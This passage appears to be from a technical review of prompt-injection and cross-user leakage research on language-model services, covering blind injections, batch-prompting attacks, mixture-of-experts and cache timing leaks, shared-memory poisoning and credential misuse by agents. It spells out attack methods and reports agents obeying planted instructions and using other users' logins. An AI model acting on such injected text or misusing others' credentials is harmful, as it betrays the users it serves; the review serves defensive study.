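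This attacker cannot see the application but has full access to the model it runs on. Without that access, attacks succeed much less often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, tuned attacks on one model and sent them to others. Attacks from a standard gradient-based method, which uses the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text should help, succeeded 58.69 per cent of the time on the first model and between 0.66 and 20.66 per cent of the time on four others.

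Li and colleagues designed their own method to transfer better. They started with attacks that people had written for an online game and trained a classifier to recognise, from a substitute model's internal activity, which ones were likely to work. They then changed the attacks word by word and tended to keep the changes that the classifier favoured. The resulting attacks succeeded 49.6 per cent of the time on average across five models, compared with 44.64 per cent for the original attacks. But one of the five was the substitute model, and on the other four the average rose only from 41.3 to 44.1 per cent. The success rate on GPT-4o-mini stayed at 23.2 per cent. Most of the blind attacker's success came from attacks that already worked, written by players who could see whether they succeeded.

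Attacks that succeeded in the past work less well as models improve. According to Kurakin and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of attacks transferred from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan succeed against some recent Gemini and Claude models. They then attacked several models, including four versions of Gemini, with teams of AI agents that shared notes and saw how the target responded to each attempt. The agents received partial credit when the target called the right tool with the wrong details, so they could tell when they were getting close. Some of the attacks succeeded against even the most robust models. These attacks asked only for harmless, irrelevant actions, to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all. The Gemini models ran without their usual external safeguards.

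### One review among a hundred

A blind attacker's text may also be a small part of what the model reads. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) studied a shopping site that asks a model to summarise a product's reviews. The attacker writes one review out of 100 and wants the summary to call the product useless. The attacker doesn't know what the other reviews say, how many there are or what order they will appear in.

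On Llama-4-17B, one of the models tested, ObliInjection succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, while two earlier methods, Neural Exec and JudgeDeceiver, succeeded 7.0 and 0.2 per cent of the time. ObliInjection averaged 99.0 per cent across seven open models. JudgeDeceiver, which was meant for models that compare answers, did better on some of the other models and averaged 56.8 per cent across the same seven.

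ObliInjection replaces the missing information with invented reviews. The attacker has another model write plausible reviews and a plausible instruction for the summary, then looks for a malicious review x that works in many different arrangements of them. The search tries to minimise

L(x) = average of −log P(r | s, reviews in random order, including x),

where r is the answer the attacker wants, s is the invented instruction and P is the probability that the model gives that answer. The average runs over random selections and orders of the invented reviews. A low value of L(x) means that the attack probably doesn't depend on where the malicious review appears. The search used only ten reviews at a time, but the result still worked among 100 real ones. For most of the models, it took less than four hours on a single graphics processor.

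The attacker in these tests again had a copy of the target model, except when the target was GPT-4o, whose parameters are private. For GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues tuned the review on five open models, and it succeeded 24.0 per cent of the time. They then used the probabilities that OpenAI's API returns with each answer, and after about 120,000 queries the success rate rose to 95.2 per cent. The same texts worked 87.3 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

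All of this feedback came from the model's supplier, not from the application that summarises the reviews. The one-way helpdesk has the same weakness. If A knows or can guess which model the company uses, A can often pay for access to it, invent some tickets and practise in private. Hiding the summaries still leaves A uncertain about the company's exact prompt and any safeguards around the model. It is a stronger defence when the company runs a model that outsiders cannot use.

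### Separating feedback from extra attempts

Attackers who see the output usually get more attempts as well, so the feedback may explain little of any increase in their success rate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of the tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise them in response to the agent, the success rate rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 per cent.

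The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49 per cent of tasks. As a rough estimate, if each of 64 attempts independently had that chance, at least one would succeed about 27 per cent of the time. The attacker reached 65.23 per cent, so the revised texts must have been better than the originals. Some of the improvement may have come from the attacking model's skill at writing injections, which it would have had without seeing any replies.

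Attacks that aimed only to change the model's answer succeeded more often than those that aimed to change something in an application. The success rates were 40.57 and 7.90 per cent against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and 81.43 and 28.52 per cent against GPT-5.5. In the one-way helpdesk, the model only writes summaries, so A would be attempting the easier kind of attack.

The number of revisions an attacker needs depends on the model. *IterInject* (2026) attacked four models with 248 cases each and let the attacker revise after each failure. Of the 635 successes, 616 came after the starting text had failed. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded in 237 cases, with the first success coming after an average of 1.62 versions. Against GLM-5.1, it succeeded in only 86, after an average of 6.21 versions. Losing feedback probably hinders an attacker less against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where almost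 any reasonable second attempt may succeed.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of feedback itself. In their tests, an agent uses several tools to complete a task, and the attacker can plant text in some of the tools' results. An attacker with feedback sees what the agent did after each injection, but not its private reasoning, and can adapt the next injection accordingly. Across 1,187 cases with at most three injections each, the attack succeeded 38.75 per cent of the time with feedback and 29.57 per cent without, so the blind attacker succeeded about three-quarters as often.

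This figure may understate the value of feedback in a long campaign. Three injections give the attacker little chance to learn, and its memory resets after each task. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed 277 rounds to defeat one of the defences, and an attacker limited to three attempts would almost certainly have failed. Zhang and colleagues had also trained their attacking model over many earlier runs, rewarding it when an attack succeeded, so even without feedback during the test it was using what it had learned from earlier feedback.

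### Fifty variants

Suppose A has 50 differently worded injections, each with a 5 per cent chance of being one that works on the helpdesk's model. If the chances are independent, all 50 fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. A can therefore send all 50 without seeing any summaries and have a 92 per cent chance that at least one works:

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Blindness limits what an attacker learns more than how much the attacker can send. If A could see the summaries, A could test the variants one at a time and stop at the first success, after about 20 attempts on average given enough variants. A could then reuse that text on this helpdesk, or on another company's if it ran the same model with a similar prompt. Attacking ten such companies would take about 30 messages. A blind attacker would send all 50 variants to each company, or 500 messages in total, and would not know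 which had worked unless a refund, a loaded image or some other outbound channel revealed it.

Reuse is valuable only if a variant that works once usually works again. If every variant instead worked at random 5 per cent of the time, the blind attacker's chance of success would still be 92 per cent. A could then use feedback to know when to stop, but not to find a variant that works reliably.

The 92 per cent figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but real attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that half of A's variants work on 10 per cent of helpdesks and none work on the rest. The average success rate is still 5 per cent, but sending all 50 variants now works only about 10 per cent of the time. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of this pattern. It calculated that an attacker who planted the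 same text in every tool result would succeed in at most 75 per cent of its scenarios, because none of the attacks tested had worked in five of them. The Sonnet 5 results in *BrowseSafe++* also suggest this pattern. At the original success rate of 2.05 per cent, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 73 per cent of the time, but the attacker succeeded only 30.66 per cent of the time, even with revisions.

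Repeated attempts still help an attacker who cannot see the output. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that, with the best arrangement of attack text, a single attempt succeeded about 14 per cent of the time on average, while a series of attempts succeeded at least once about 35 per cent of the time. The paper also suggests that detailed gradient information may add little to broad random exploration. If so, an attacker can make up for some of the missing feedback by trying varied attacks.

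Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the helpdesk accepts five tickets a day from each customer, a blind attacker's chance of at least one success on the first day is about 23 per cent. Reaching 92 per cent takes ten days, or one day with ten accounts. The limit also slows an attacker who can see the summaries, but only until they find a variant that works. After that, each attack needs only one ticket. A customer could put several variants into a single ticket, but the variants might interfere with each other, and staff would be more likely to notice something odd.

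A more resistant model makes a rate limit more effective. If each variant has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, the blind attacker has a 22 per cent chance of success with 50 variants and needs about 500 for a 92 per cent chance. Catching failed attempts also helps. Suppose each variant has the original 5 per cent chance of working, but staff recognise one failed injection in ten and immediately block the sender for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is then only about a third, however many variants remain.

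## Experiments on several users' requests processed together

A company with many customers can cut its costs by handling several requests at once. In *batch prompting*, it joins several customers' questions into one prompt and splits the model's reply into separate answers. It can also keep each prompt separate and run them side by side on the same hardware, which is common practice. Only batch prompting lets the model read one customer's words while answering another. If the helpdesk used it, an instruction in customer A's question could alter customer B's answer, because both questions would be in the same prompt.

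Separate prompts on shared hardware are much safer, but they can still affect each other, or reveal something about each other, when the system takes certain shortcuts to save computing time.

### Five questions in one prompt

Batch prompting saves money when many questions share the same long introduction, such as a document or a set of worked examples, because the model processes the introduction once instead of once per question. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, built the BatchSafeBench benchmark to test whether one user in a batch can change everyone else's answers.

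Yue and Yao took 200 school maths problems and 200 reading-comprehension questions from existing datasets and grouped them into 80 batches of five. They then wrote 150 attack instructions with GPT-4o's help. Fifty add something to every answer, such as a link to a phishing site. The other 100 corrupt the answers, for example by subtracting 1 from every result, with 50 written for maths and 50 for reading comprehension. They tested each batch with 100 instructions, adding one at a time to a randomly chosen question, for a total of 8,000 attacked batches. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers the attack had changed as intended.

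The table gives the average percentage of answers that the attack changed. The last two columns give the results when the prompt also included an instruction to treat every question independently, first for the ordinary attacks and then for attacks that included an instruction to ignore that rule.

| Model | No defence | Told to treat questions independently | Attack tells it to ignore that rule |
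|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2 | 52.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 batches only) | 96.8 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

Attacks that corrupted the answers reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths problems from 92.0 to 24.6 per cent. Attacks that only added text left it at 90.3 per cent, so most customers would have received a correct answer with a phishing link attached. Such attacks may be harder to notice. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack because, according to Yue and Yao, they follow instructions better.

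No model refused an attacked batch or flagged it as unsafe in the main test. When Yue and Yao changed the added text to hate speech, the attack's success rate fell to 30.9 per cent on GPT-4o and 10.1 per cent on Claude, and most models refused some batches. The offensive wording seems to have triggered the refusals, since one user's instructions about another's answer had not done so in the main test.

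The attack worked best from the first question in the batch, followed by the last, and worst from the middle. On Claude, the success rate differed by up to 27 per cent between the beginning and the middle. Larger batches gave little protection. With ten questions instead of five, the success rate on GPT-4o was still 91.9 per cent, and each attack could reach nine other customers instead of four.

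Batch prompting also lets the attacker check whether the injection worked. An instruction that applies to every answer also applies to A's own, so if A's reply contains the link, the other customers' replies probably do too.

### Asking the model to keep questions apart

The instruction to treat questions independently halved the attack success rate on GPT-4o and almost eliminated it on Claude. On GPT-4o, however, one extra sentence from the attacker removed most of the benefit. Claude's resistance is impressive, but Yue and Yao wrote the sentence by hand and did not let an attacker refine it. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked strong against fixed attacks.

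Yue and Yao also trained a classifier to recognise attacked batches from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. A service could then process suspicious batches one question at a time. When the classifier had seen the same attack instructions in training, it was right 98.1 per cent of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and 94.3 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B, the only two models tested. With unfamiliar instructions, the reported averages were 93.2 per cent for Llama and 92.1 per cent for Qwen. The Llama figure is doubtful, because the four results behind it average 94.3 and are identical to Qwen's results with familiar instructions, so they were probably copied from the wrong row.

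An accuracy of about 95 per cent could be useful. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of attacked batches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and one batch in 1,000 contains an attack. Out of 100,000 batches, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag about 5,000 harmless batches. The false alarms would be tolerable, because the company loses only the savings on one batch each time. But an attacker can try again after a failure, and the experiment did not include attacks designed to fool the classifier. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model through an API normally lacks.

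### Harmful requests among harmless ones

Newer models have replaced all seven that Yue and Yao tested, so the percentages are better evidence of a weak design than of today's success rates. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested batch prompting on more recent models by placing one harmful request among several harmless questions and checking whether the model answered it. In that threat model, one person writes the whole batch, so this is a form of jailbreaking, not an attack on other users.

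GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash answered none of 100 harmful requests when each was sent alone, but answered 52, 66 and 53 per cent of them, respectively, in a batch. The rate rose steeply over the first few added questions and then levelled off. Position also mattered, as GPT-5.3-Chat answered 51 per cent of the requests when they came first of seven and 33 per cent when they came last. In the open models that Kim and colleagues examined, the internal signal associated with refusing grew weaker as the batch grew.

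In a service that processes strangers' questions together, one user's innocent question could help another get an answer that the model would otherwise have refused. This kind of cross-user influence needs no injected instruction.

Training can fix this problem. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 five-question batches to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 41.3 to 0.5 per cent. Just showing it good replies reduced the share to 23.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues did not test whether such training also stops one user's instructions from changing another's answer. External filters were less reliable than the training. Llama Guard 4, a model that screens prompts, caught 92 per cent of the harmful requests when they were sent alone but only 27 per cent when they were in batches of nine.

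### Separate calls for separate robots

The obvious remedy is to call the model separately for each user. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this with simulated robots in place of customers. The robots work together to put food in a fridge in a virtual kitchen. By default, a single call to GPT-4o mini takes in all the robots' observations and chooses an action for each. The researchers added a false safety notice to the observations of one robot, Alice. The notice told Alice to break a mug and an egg.

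A second robot, Bob, carried out at least one of the harmful actions in three of five runs with the shared call, although Bob's own observations were clean. Bob did so in none of the five runs with separate calls. In a version with three robots and separate calls, neither of Alice's teammates did anything harmful in any of five runs.

Five runs per design are very few. If separate calls made no difference, all three affected runs would fall in the shared group by chance about one time in twelve. But an earlier round of the same experiment, also with a shared call, had affected Bob in all five runs. Across both rounds, Bob was affected in eight of ten runs with a shared call and none of the five with separate calls, which is hard to explain by chance. Some of the paper's other figures are less dependable. One table gives a rate of 50 per cent for conditions with five runs each, which is impossible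 because half of five is not a whole number.

Separate calls did not make any robot more resistant. Alice still received the notice, and her average rose from 0.8 harmful actions per run with the shared call to 4.4 with separate calls. In the shared call, the model had assigned most of the breaking to Bob. When both robots received the notice, Bob took harmful actions in every run with either design.

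The separate calls still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five runs, the planner added a harmful task, such as breaking the mug, to Bob's list, but Bob never carried it out. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried 12 other versions of the notice. The last presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was moving, and it reached Bob through the shared memory. Bob broke the egg in one of five runs, after finishing the fridge task. Separate memories would block this route but make it harder for the robots to cooperate, and the researchers did not test them. Helpdesk customers do not need to cooperate, so the company would lose less by separating everything.

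A notice given to the robot Alice, whose observations came first in the prompt, affected the robot Bob, but a notice given to Bob never affected Alice. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reads Bob's notice. This can't be right as stated, because a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. In BatchSafeBench, instructions in the last question also changed the answers to earlier questions. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend putting the least trusted text last, but relying on that order for protection would be unsafe while the pattern is unexplained.

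### Separate prompts in one hardware batch

A graphics processor often runs separate calls in parallel as a single batch. This is essentially harmless in a *dense* model, where every token passes through the same parameters. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that the computation for one prompt in the batch cannot affect that for another in such a model.

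Some *mixture-of-experts* models are an exception. Their layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck, so some systems limit how many tokens each expert may process from a batch. A common formula for the limit is

limit = kCBT / n,

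where B is the number of prompts in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, k the number of experts per token, n the number of experts in the layer, and C a margin for uneven demand. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. One person's prompt can therefore take places that someone else's prompt would have used.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer. They made a batch of eight 12-token prompts and limited each expert to 38 of the 96 tokens. The attacker wrote the first seven prompts. The victim's prompt came last and asked for the sum of 1 and 1. In each round, a random search replaced up to 35 of the attacker's 84 tokens and kept the changes if they made the correct answer less likely. By the 60th round, the attacker's tokens had filled one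 expert and displaced the victim's token, and "1" had replaced "2" as the most likely answer.

The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who could choose the order of the batch and see the model's raw scores. The model initially gave "2" a probability of only 25.9 per cent. Hayes and colleagues had also added the limit on how many tokens each expert could take themselves, since Mixtral's default software has no such limit and is not vulnerable. The attack failed when each expert could take at least half the tokens in the batch, and also when the researchers shuffled the prompts.

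Yona and colleagues showed that a different design, *expert choice* routing, can reveal another user's prompt. In this design, each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full. The attacker guesses the next token of the victim's prompt and fills up an expert until only one place remains. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the victim's token have the same score, and the place goes to whichever comes first in the batch. If the guess is wrong, the scores differ and the order doesn't matter. The attacker sends the batch twice with the order swapped, and checks whether the output for their own prompt changes. Two queries are enough to confirm a guess at the victim's entire prompt. To recover an unknown prompt, the attacker guesses one token at a time.

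This method fully recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, with about 100 queries to the target model per token. But Yona and colleagues had modified the first two layers of Mixtral to use expert choice routing, allowed only 27 possible characters, and rounded some of the numbers to make ties more likely. The attacker also had a copy of the model and controlled the order of the batch. Working out which experts had processed a token could require checking 2^(DN) combinations for D layers of N experts, or 65,536 for two layers of eight experts. Each additional layer of eight experts multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues concluded that the attack was not yet feasible against real systems.

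Whether a current service has this weakness depends on how it routes tokens to experts. If the router chooses experts for each token separately and there is no limit on how many tokens an expert can accept, one user's prompt cannot change another's answer in this way. Neither study tested a commercial service, and Hayes and colleagues were unsure whether the attack posed a practical risk.

*RepetitionCurse* (2025), a later paper on these models, describes inputs that send all their tokens to the same few experts, which can overload the processors that hold those experts and cause delay. The attacker can't choose these experts, and there is no real delay in a layer where they sit on different processors. Strict noninterference would count even a delay as influence if B could measure it.

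### What response times reveal

Timing can also reveal what someone else has typed. Before a model writes its first word, it computes internal values for every token in the prompt. Serving software often stores these values and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, so that the later answer starts sooner. If customers share this *prefix cache*, A can send a guess at B's prompt and time the reply. A faster start suggests that B's prompt began with the same text, so B's input affects what A observes even though B's answer is unchanged.

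Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on vLLM, an open-source serving engine, with a 7-billion-parameter model. When two prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the answer began after 32.8 milliseconds with the cache and 149.6 milliseconds without it.

Some early attacks used such differences to reconstruct a prompt one token at a time. This has become much harder on vLLM, which now stores text in blocks of 16 tokens by default. An attacker has to guess a whole block correctly to see any effect, and with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But many business prompts follow a template. Addagada points out that if the attacker knows everything except an eight-digit account number, there are only 10⁸ possibilities, and checking one number takes a single request. In the helpdesk, A could try to find out whether anyone had recently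 asked about a certain account.

That single request may not show whether A's guess is correct. The template before the account number matches regardless of the guess, so a correct guess saves time only on the block that contains the number and on any matching text after it. Addagada's measurements imply a saving of about 0.055 milliseconds per token, or slightly less than 1 millisecond per block, which ordinary variations in response time could easily hide. A also can't get a clearer reading by repeating the request, because A's own guess is now in the cache. A long fixed passage after the account number would make the difference easier to see. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) similarly found that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the matching text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

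Even in the one-way arrangement, the cache could in principle let A confirm that the helpdesk produced the hoped-for summary. If the helpdesk put its summaries into later prompts, A could test whether a prompt containing that summary was in the cache. This is probably a remote risk, because A would need access to the same cache and would have to know every word that came before the summary.

The simplest defence is to mix a secret value for each customer into the labels that the cache uses to find stored text, so that identical prompts from A and B no longer match. vLLM offers this as an option, but using it also stops customers from sharing stored text for the harmless parts of a prompt, such as the company's instructions. Addagada suggests adding the secret only where the private part begins. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada calculated, but did not measure,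 that this would keep 93 per cent of the time saved by caching.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises the timing. It counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays the replies so that they look uncached. In tests on three families of models, this reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing. The defence works against someone reconstructing a long secret, who needs many attempts. It doesn't delay the first few guesses, so it offers little protection when A wants to check one account number.

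Large API providers keep the caches of different organisations apart. Jaiswal (2024) wrote in *Prompt Caching 101* that only members of the same organisation can access shared caches at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that different organisations never share caches. A therefore cannot probe the helpdesk's cache from a separate account with the provider. But the provider treats the helpdesk as one organisation, so A's and B's questions to the chatbot may still share a cache.

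OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching warns of this kind of probing and suggests giving each customer a separate cache key. The helpdesk's code must supply the right key with every request. Recent OpenAI models also reuse text only up to certain points, by default the ends of messages, and only when the matching part is at least 1,024 tokens long. A would therefore have to guess B's whole message instead of working word by word, but could still test a guess at a message that follows a known template. OpenAI's API also reports how many tokens came from the cache. That number would reveal a match much more clearly than a difference in timing, so the helpdesk should not show it to customers who share a key.

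## Experiments on memory and documents shared between users

Separate model calls keep two customers apart only if nothing carries over between calls. Many assistants now store notes, earlier answers or whole conversations in a memory, which the software searches when a new request arrives. If several people share that memory, one person's words can appear in another's prompt weeks later, even though no single call handled both requests.

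### From one user's request to another's prompt

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe such a system with three operations. Suppose the shared memory is S when customer A sends a request x and gets an answer y. The system writes a record of the exchange, which produces a new memory:

S′ = W(S, A, x, y).

Later, customer B sends a request x′. The system retrieves part of the memory and gives it to the model along with B's request:

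z = R(S′, B, x′)

answer to B = f(B, x′, z).

Each customer has a separate model call f, but A may have written z, which is ordinary text in B's prompt. Per-user isolation therefore depends on R, which must use B's identity to decide what B may receive. Simple retrieval often ignores identity. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that such retrieval selects records mainly by how closely their embeddings match the request, so a customer-support agent can retrieve billing notes meant only for finance agents.

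NVIDIA's book service had the same weakness, but an attacker there had to fill in a database field, whereas an assistant with a memory writes its own entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. A user may ask the agent to remember something, or the agent may summarise a conversation, note what it saw on a web page or receive a record from another agent. Anyone whose text affects a stored entry becomes a producer for every later prompt that retrieves that entry. Storage can also give a claim more authority. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues that the survey cites, users' claims sometimes appeared in the stored notes with more confidence than the users had expressed.

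### Reasonable habits in the wrong place

Yang and colleagues tested whether honest users can mislead each other in this way. They used two agents, both running on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital records from two datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and keeps earlier questions with the code that answered them. The second works in a simulated Slack workspace and sees every user's earlier conversations.

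Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them. In one case, a user asks the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. When another user then asks for the five most frequent lab tests, the agent includes cultures in the list. The researchers tested each convention on up to three later tasks and ran each task three times. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention, then compared the results with and without it, which applies the test for noninterference to a few chosen inputs.

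The answer changed in 59.6 per cent of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7 per cent on eICU and 57.4 per cent in Slack. The rates in a real office would probably be lower, because the researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and paired them with related tasks. But the errors could easily go unnoticed. On eICU, the agent gave a wrong answer in 98 per cent of the failures and no answer in only 2 per cent.

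Cleaning the text before storing it helped in some cases. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each exchange to remove personal preferences and local rules, or store nothing if it could not separate them from the useful part. The rate fell from 57 to 6 per cent in Slack, from 71 to 33 per cent on eICU and from 60 to 41 per cent on MIMIC-III. Cleaning worked less well for EHRAgent because its memory contains code. The model could delete a sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the stored program still rounding them. Cleaning had even less effect on conventions that shaped a whole procedure. For these, the rate fell only from 44 to 41 per cent on MIMIC-III and from 64 to 50 per cent on eICU.

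All of these users were honest. A dishonest customer could look for wording that survives the rewriting, or aim an injection at the rewriting model itself, since it has to read the customer's text.

### Someone else's password

A shared memory can also lead an agent to act in the wrong person's account. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They pooled 763 past logins in one memory and let the agent retrieve five notes per task. Another user's login reached the prompt for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, the figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 per cent. Only a separate store for each user eliminated the problem.

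The agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described past episodes, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. To make the mistake more likely, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with someone else's and presented it as the user's record. Each of the seven models tested used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15.

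A test that checks only whether the agent finished the task can miss that it used another person's login. Three of the models passed AppWorld's official check in 29 runs where they had done so. In one run, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's tests.

So and colleagues break the risk into three factors:

P(harm) = P(login reaches the prompt) × P(agent uses it, if it does) × P(account changes, if the agent uses it).

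Separate stores reduce the first factor to zero, and naming the owner in each note reduces the second. In pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owner, misuse fell from 92 out of 305 to 1 out of 305 when they did. However, the names also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when every login in its memory was correct. A wrong name brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the account that was logged in when the system wrote the note, not from anything in the text.

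Nobody in these tests tried to get a login. A dishonest user could ask the model to repeat its notes, so the low rate of accidental misuse offers little reassurance once a password is in the wrong prompt.

### Text planted for later

Two earlier studies combined a shared memory with a deliberate attacker. In MINJA, by Dong and colleagues, the attacker has no access to the memory and only sends the agent queries. The queries lead the agent itself to write a malicious record, which the system later retrieves when another user asks a related question. MURMUR, by Patlan and colleagues, is the source of the Slack workspace in Yang and colleagues' tests. It showed that one member of a group can influence the agent's later work for the others through their shared conversation history. In both attacks, the attacker can be an ordinary user.

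Most of the newer attack tests follow a single user over time. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called the Sleeper Attack. An agent reads a malicious web page or tool result while working on one request. The text does no harm at first, but it stays in the conversation history, the memory or a *skill* (a stored set of instructions for a type of task). It takes effect when the same user later makes a harmless request.

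The researchers wrote 474 cases and ran each as an immediate attack and through each of the three kinds of storage, for a total of 1,896 tests. Another model simulated the tools' results. Some attacks planted a command that waited for a later task, and others planted one that made the agent first ask the user for missing information. A third group planted false information without a command.

More than half of the attacks of each type succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash, one of seven models tested. False information was the greatest risk overall, and skills were the most vulnerable kind of storage. Models that mostly resisted the immediate attacks could still fail later. Li and colleagues also reproduced the attack in OpenCode, a real agent framework, using isolated workspaces.

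Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured separately whether an assistant saves a planted instruction and whether it later acts on it. In 36 of their cases, a personal assistant reads such an instruction and can save it to its memory file. The user then makes a related request in each of five new sessions. Qwen3-235B saved the instruction in 24 cases and acted on it in 14 to 17 of the 36 in each later session. GPT-5.4 saved it in only three cases but acted on it in all three in every session. The effect did not fade over the five sessions for any of the five models, although three cases are too few to say much about GPT-5.4.

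Xu and colleagues wrapped the text stored in a model's memory in a label that marked it as untrusted. The label made three models less likely to save planted instructions, but it rarely stopped them from acting on instructions they had saved. It did so in only one of six combinations of model and attack route, and a repeat without the label suggested that this result could be due to chance.

| Test | Who supplied the stored text | Who suffers later | Deliberate attack? |
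|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One user | Another user | No |
| So and colleagues | One user | The same person, while the agent serves another user | No |
| MINJA | One user | Another user | Yes |
| MURMUR | One user | Other members of the group | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | An outside source | The user whose agent read it | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | An outside source | The user whose agent read it | Yes |

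The single-user tests are still relevant to the helpdesk. If its agent saves a planted instruction to shared memory while serving A, the instruction could take effect in a later session with B. The success rate might differ, however, because B's question has to retrieve the planted text from among everyone else's records, whereas the software in the tests by Xu and colleagues loaded the memory file at the start of every session.

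### Three places to check the owner

If models often act on whatever their memory contains, ordinary code has to control what reaches them. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, in which searching a memory shared by synthetic users returned other users' entries. Three remedies each blocked the leak: giving every user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result before it reached the model.

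All three aim at the same condition. If M is the whole memory and scope(m) lists the people who may receive record m, a search by user v must satisfy

R(M, v, request) ⊆ {m in M : v is in scope(m)}.

With separate stores, the code has to choose the right store once, and a search of B's store cannot return A's ticket by mistake, whereas every function that searches a pooled store needs the filter. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that AgentMemory failed its test of isolation between users. A later bug report identified a shared search function that did not filter records by agent.

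A check after the search can catch such a mistake, but it can also leave B with too few records. Suppose the search returns the five records most similar to B's question and the code then deletes those that belong to others. If four belong to A, B gets only one, even if several more of B's records ranked lower in the search. This could happen often in a large pool. In So and colleagues' shared store, every note retrieved belonged to someone else for 79.5 per cent of the required apps.

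A could exploit this by filing dozens of tickets that resemble B's likely question. If these take all five places, the check deletes them all, and the model answers B without B's own earlier tickets. B receives none of A's text, but A has still changed B's answer, so the matrix entry F[A,B] is 1. Filtering by owner before choosing the top five prevents this, though the later check is still worth having as a second barrier.

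Checking ownership is harder when the memory combines records. If the agent condenses A's and B's tickets into one lesson about a common fault, the lesson has no single owner. Lin and colleagues require the system to check each contributing record separately before releasing such a summary. The system can do this only if it has kept track of which records went into the summary.

### Content that every participant may read

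Keeping only a user's own records is too strict for colleagues, who need to share some documents and not others. People also disagree about what is private, so a fixed list of private topics wouldn't solve this. In a test of memory leaks, *Who Remembers What?* (2026) used survey responses to decide which facts were private, so the same kind of fact could be private for one user and not for another. Companies usually keep a list of permitted readers for each document.

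Even a correct list can fail if the software checks only the person who uses the assistant. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give an example from email in *Position*. Bob writes to Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her files, finds a figure of 7 million dollars and suggests 7 May. Alice is allowed to read the revenue, so the search passes a check of her permissions. The draft looks harmless, so she approves it, and Bob learns the figure from the date.

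Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose *participant-aware access control*. The assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to read it. If P is the set of participants and L(d) is the list of people who may read document d, the rule is

use d only if P ⊆ L(d).

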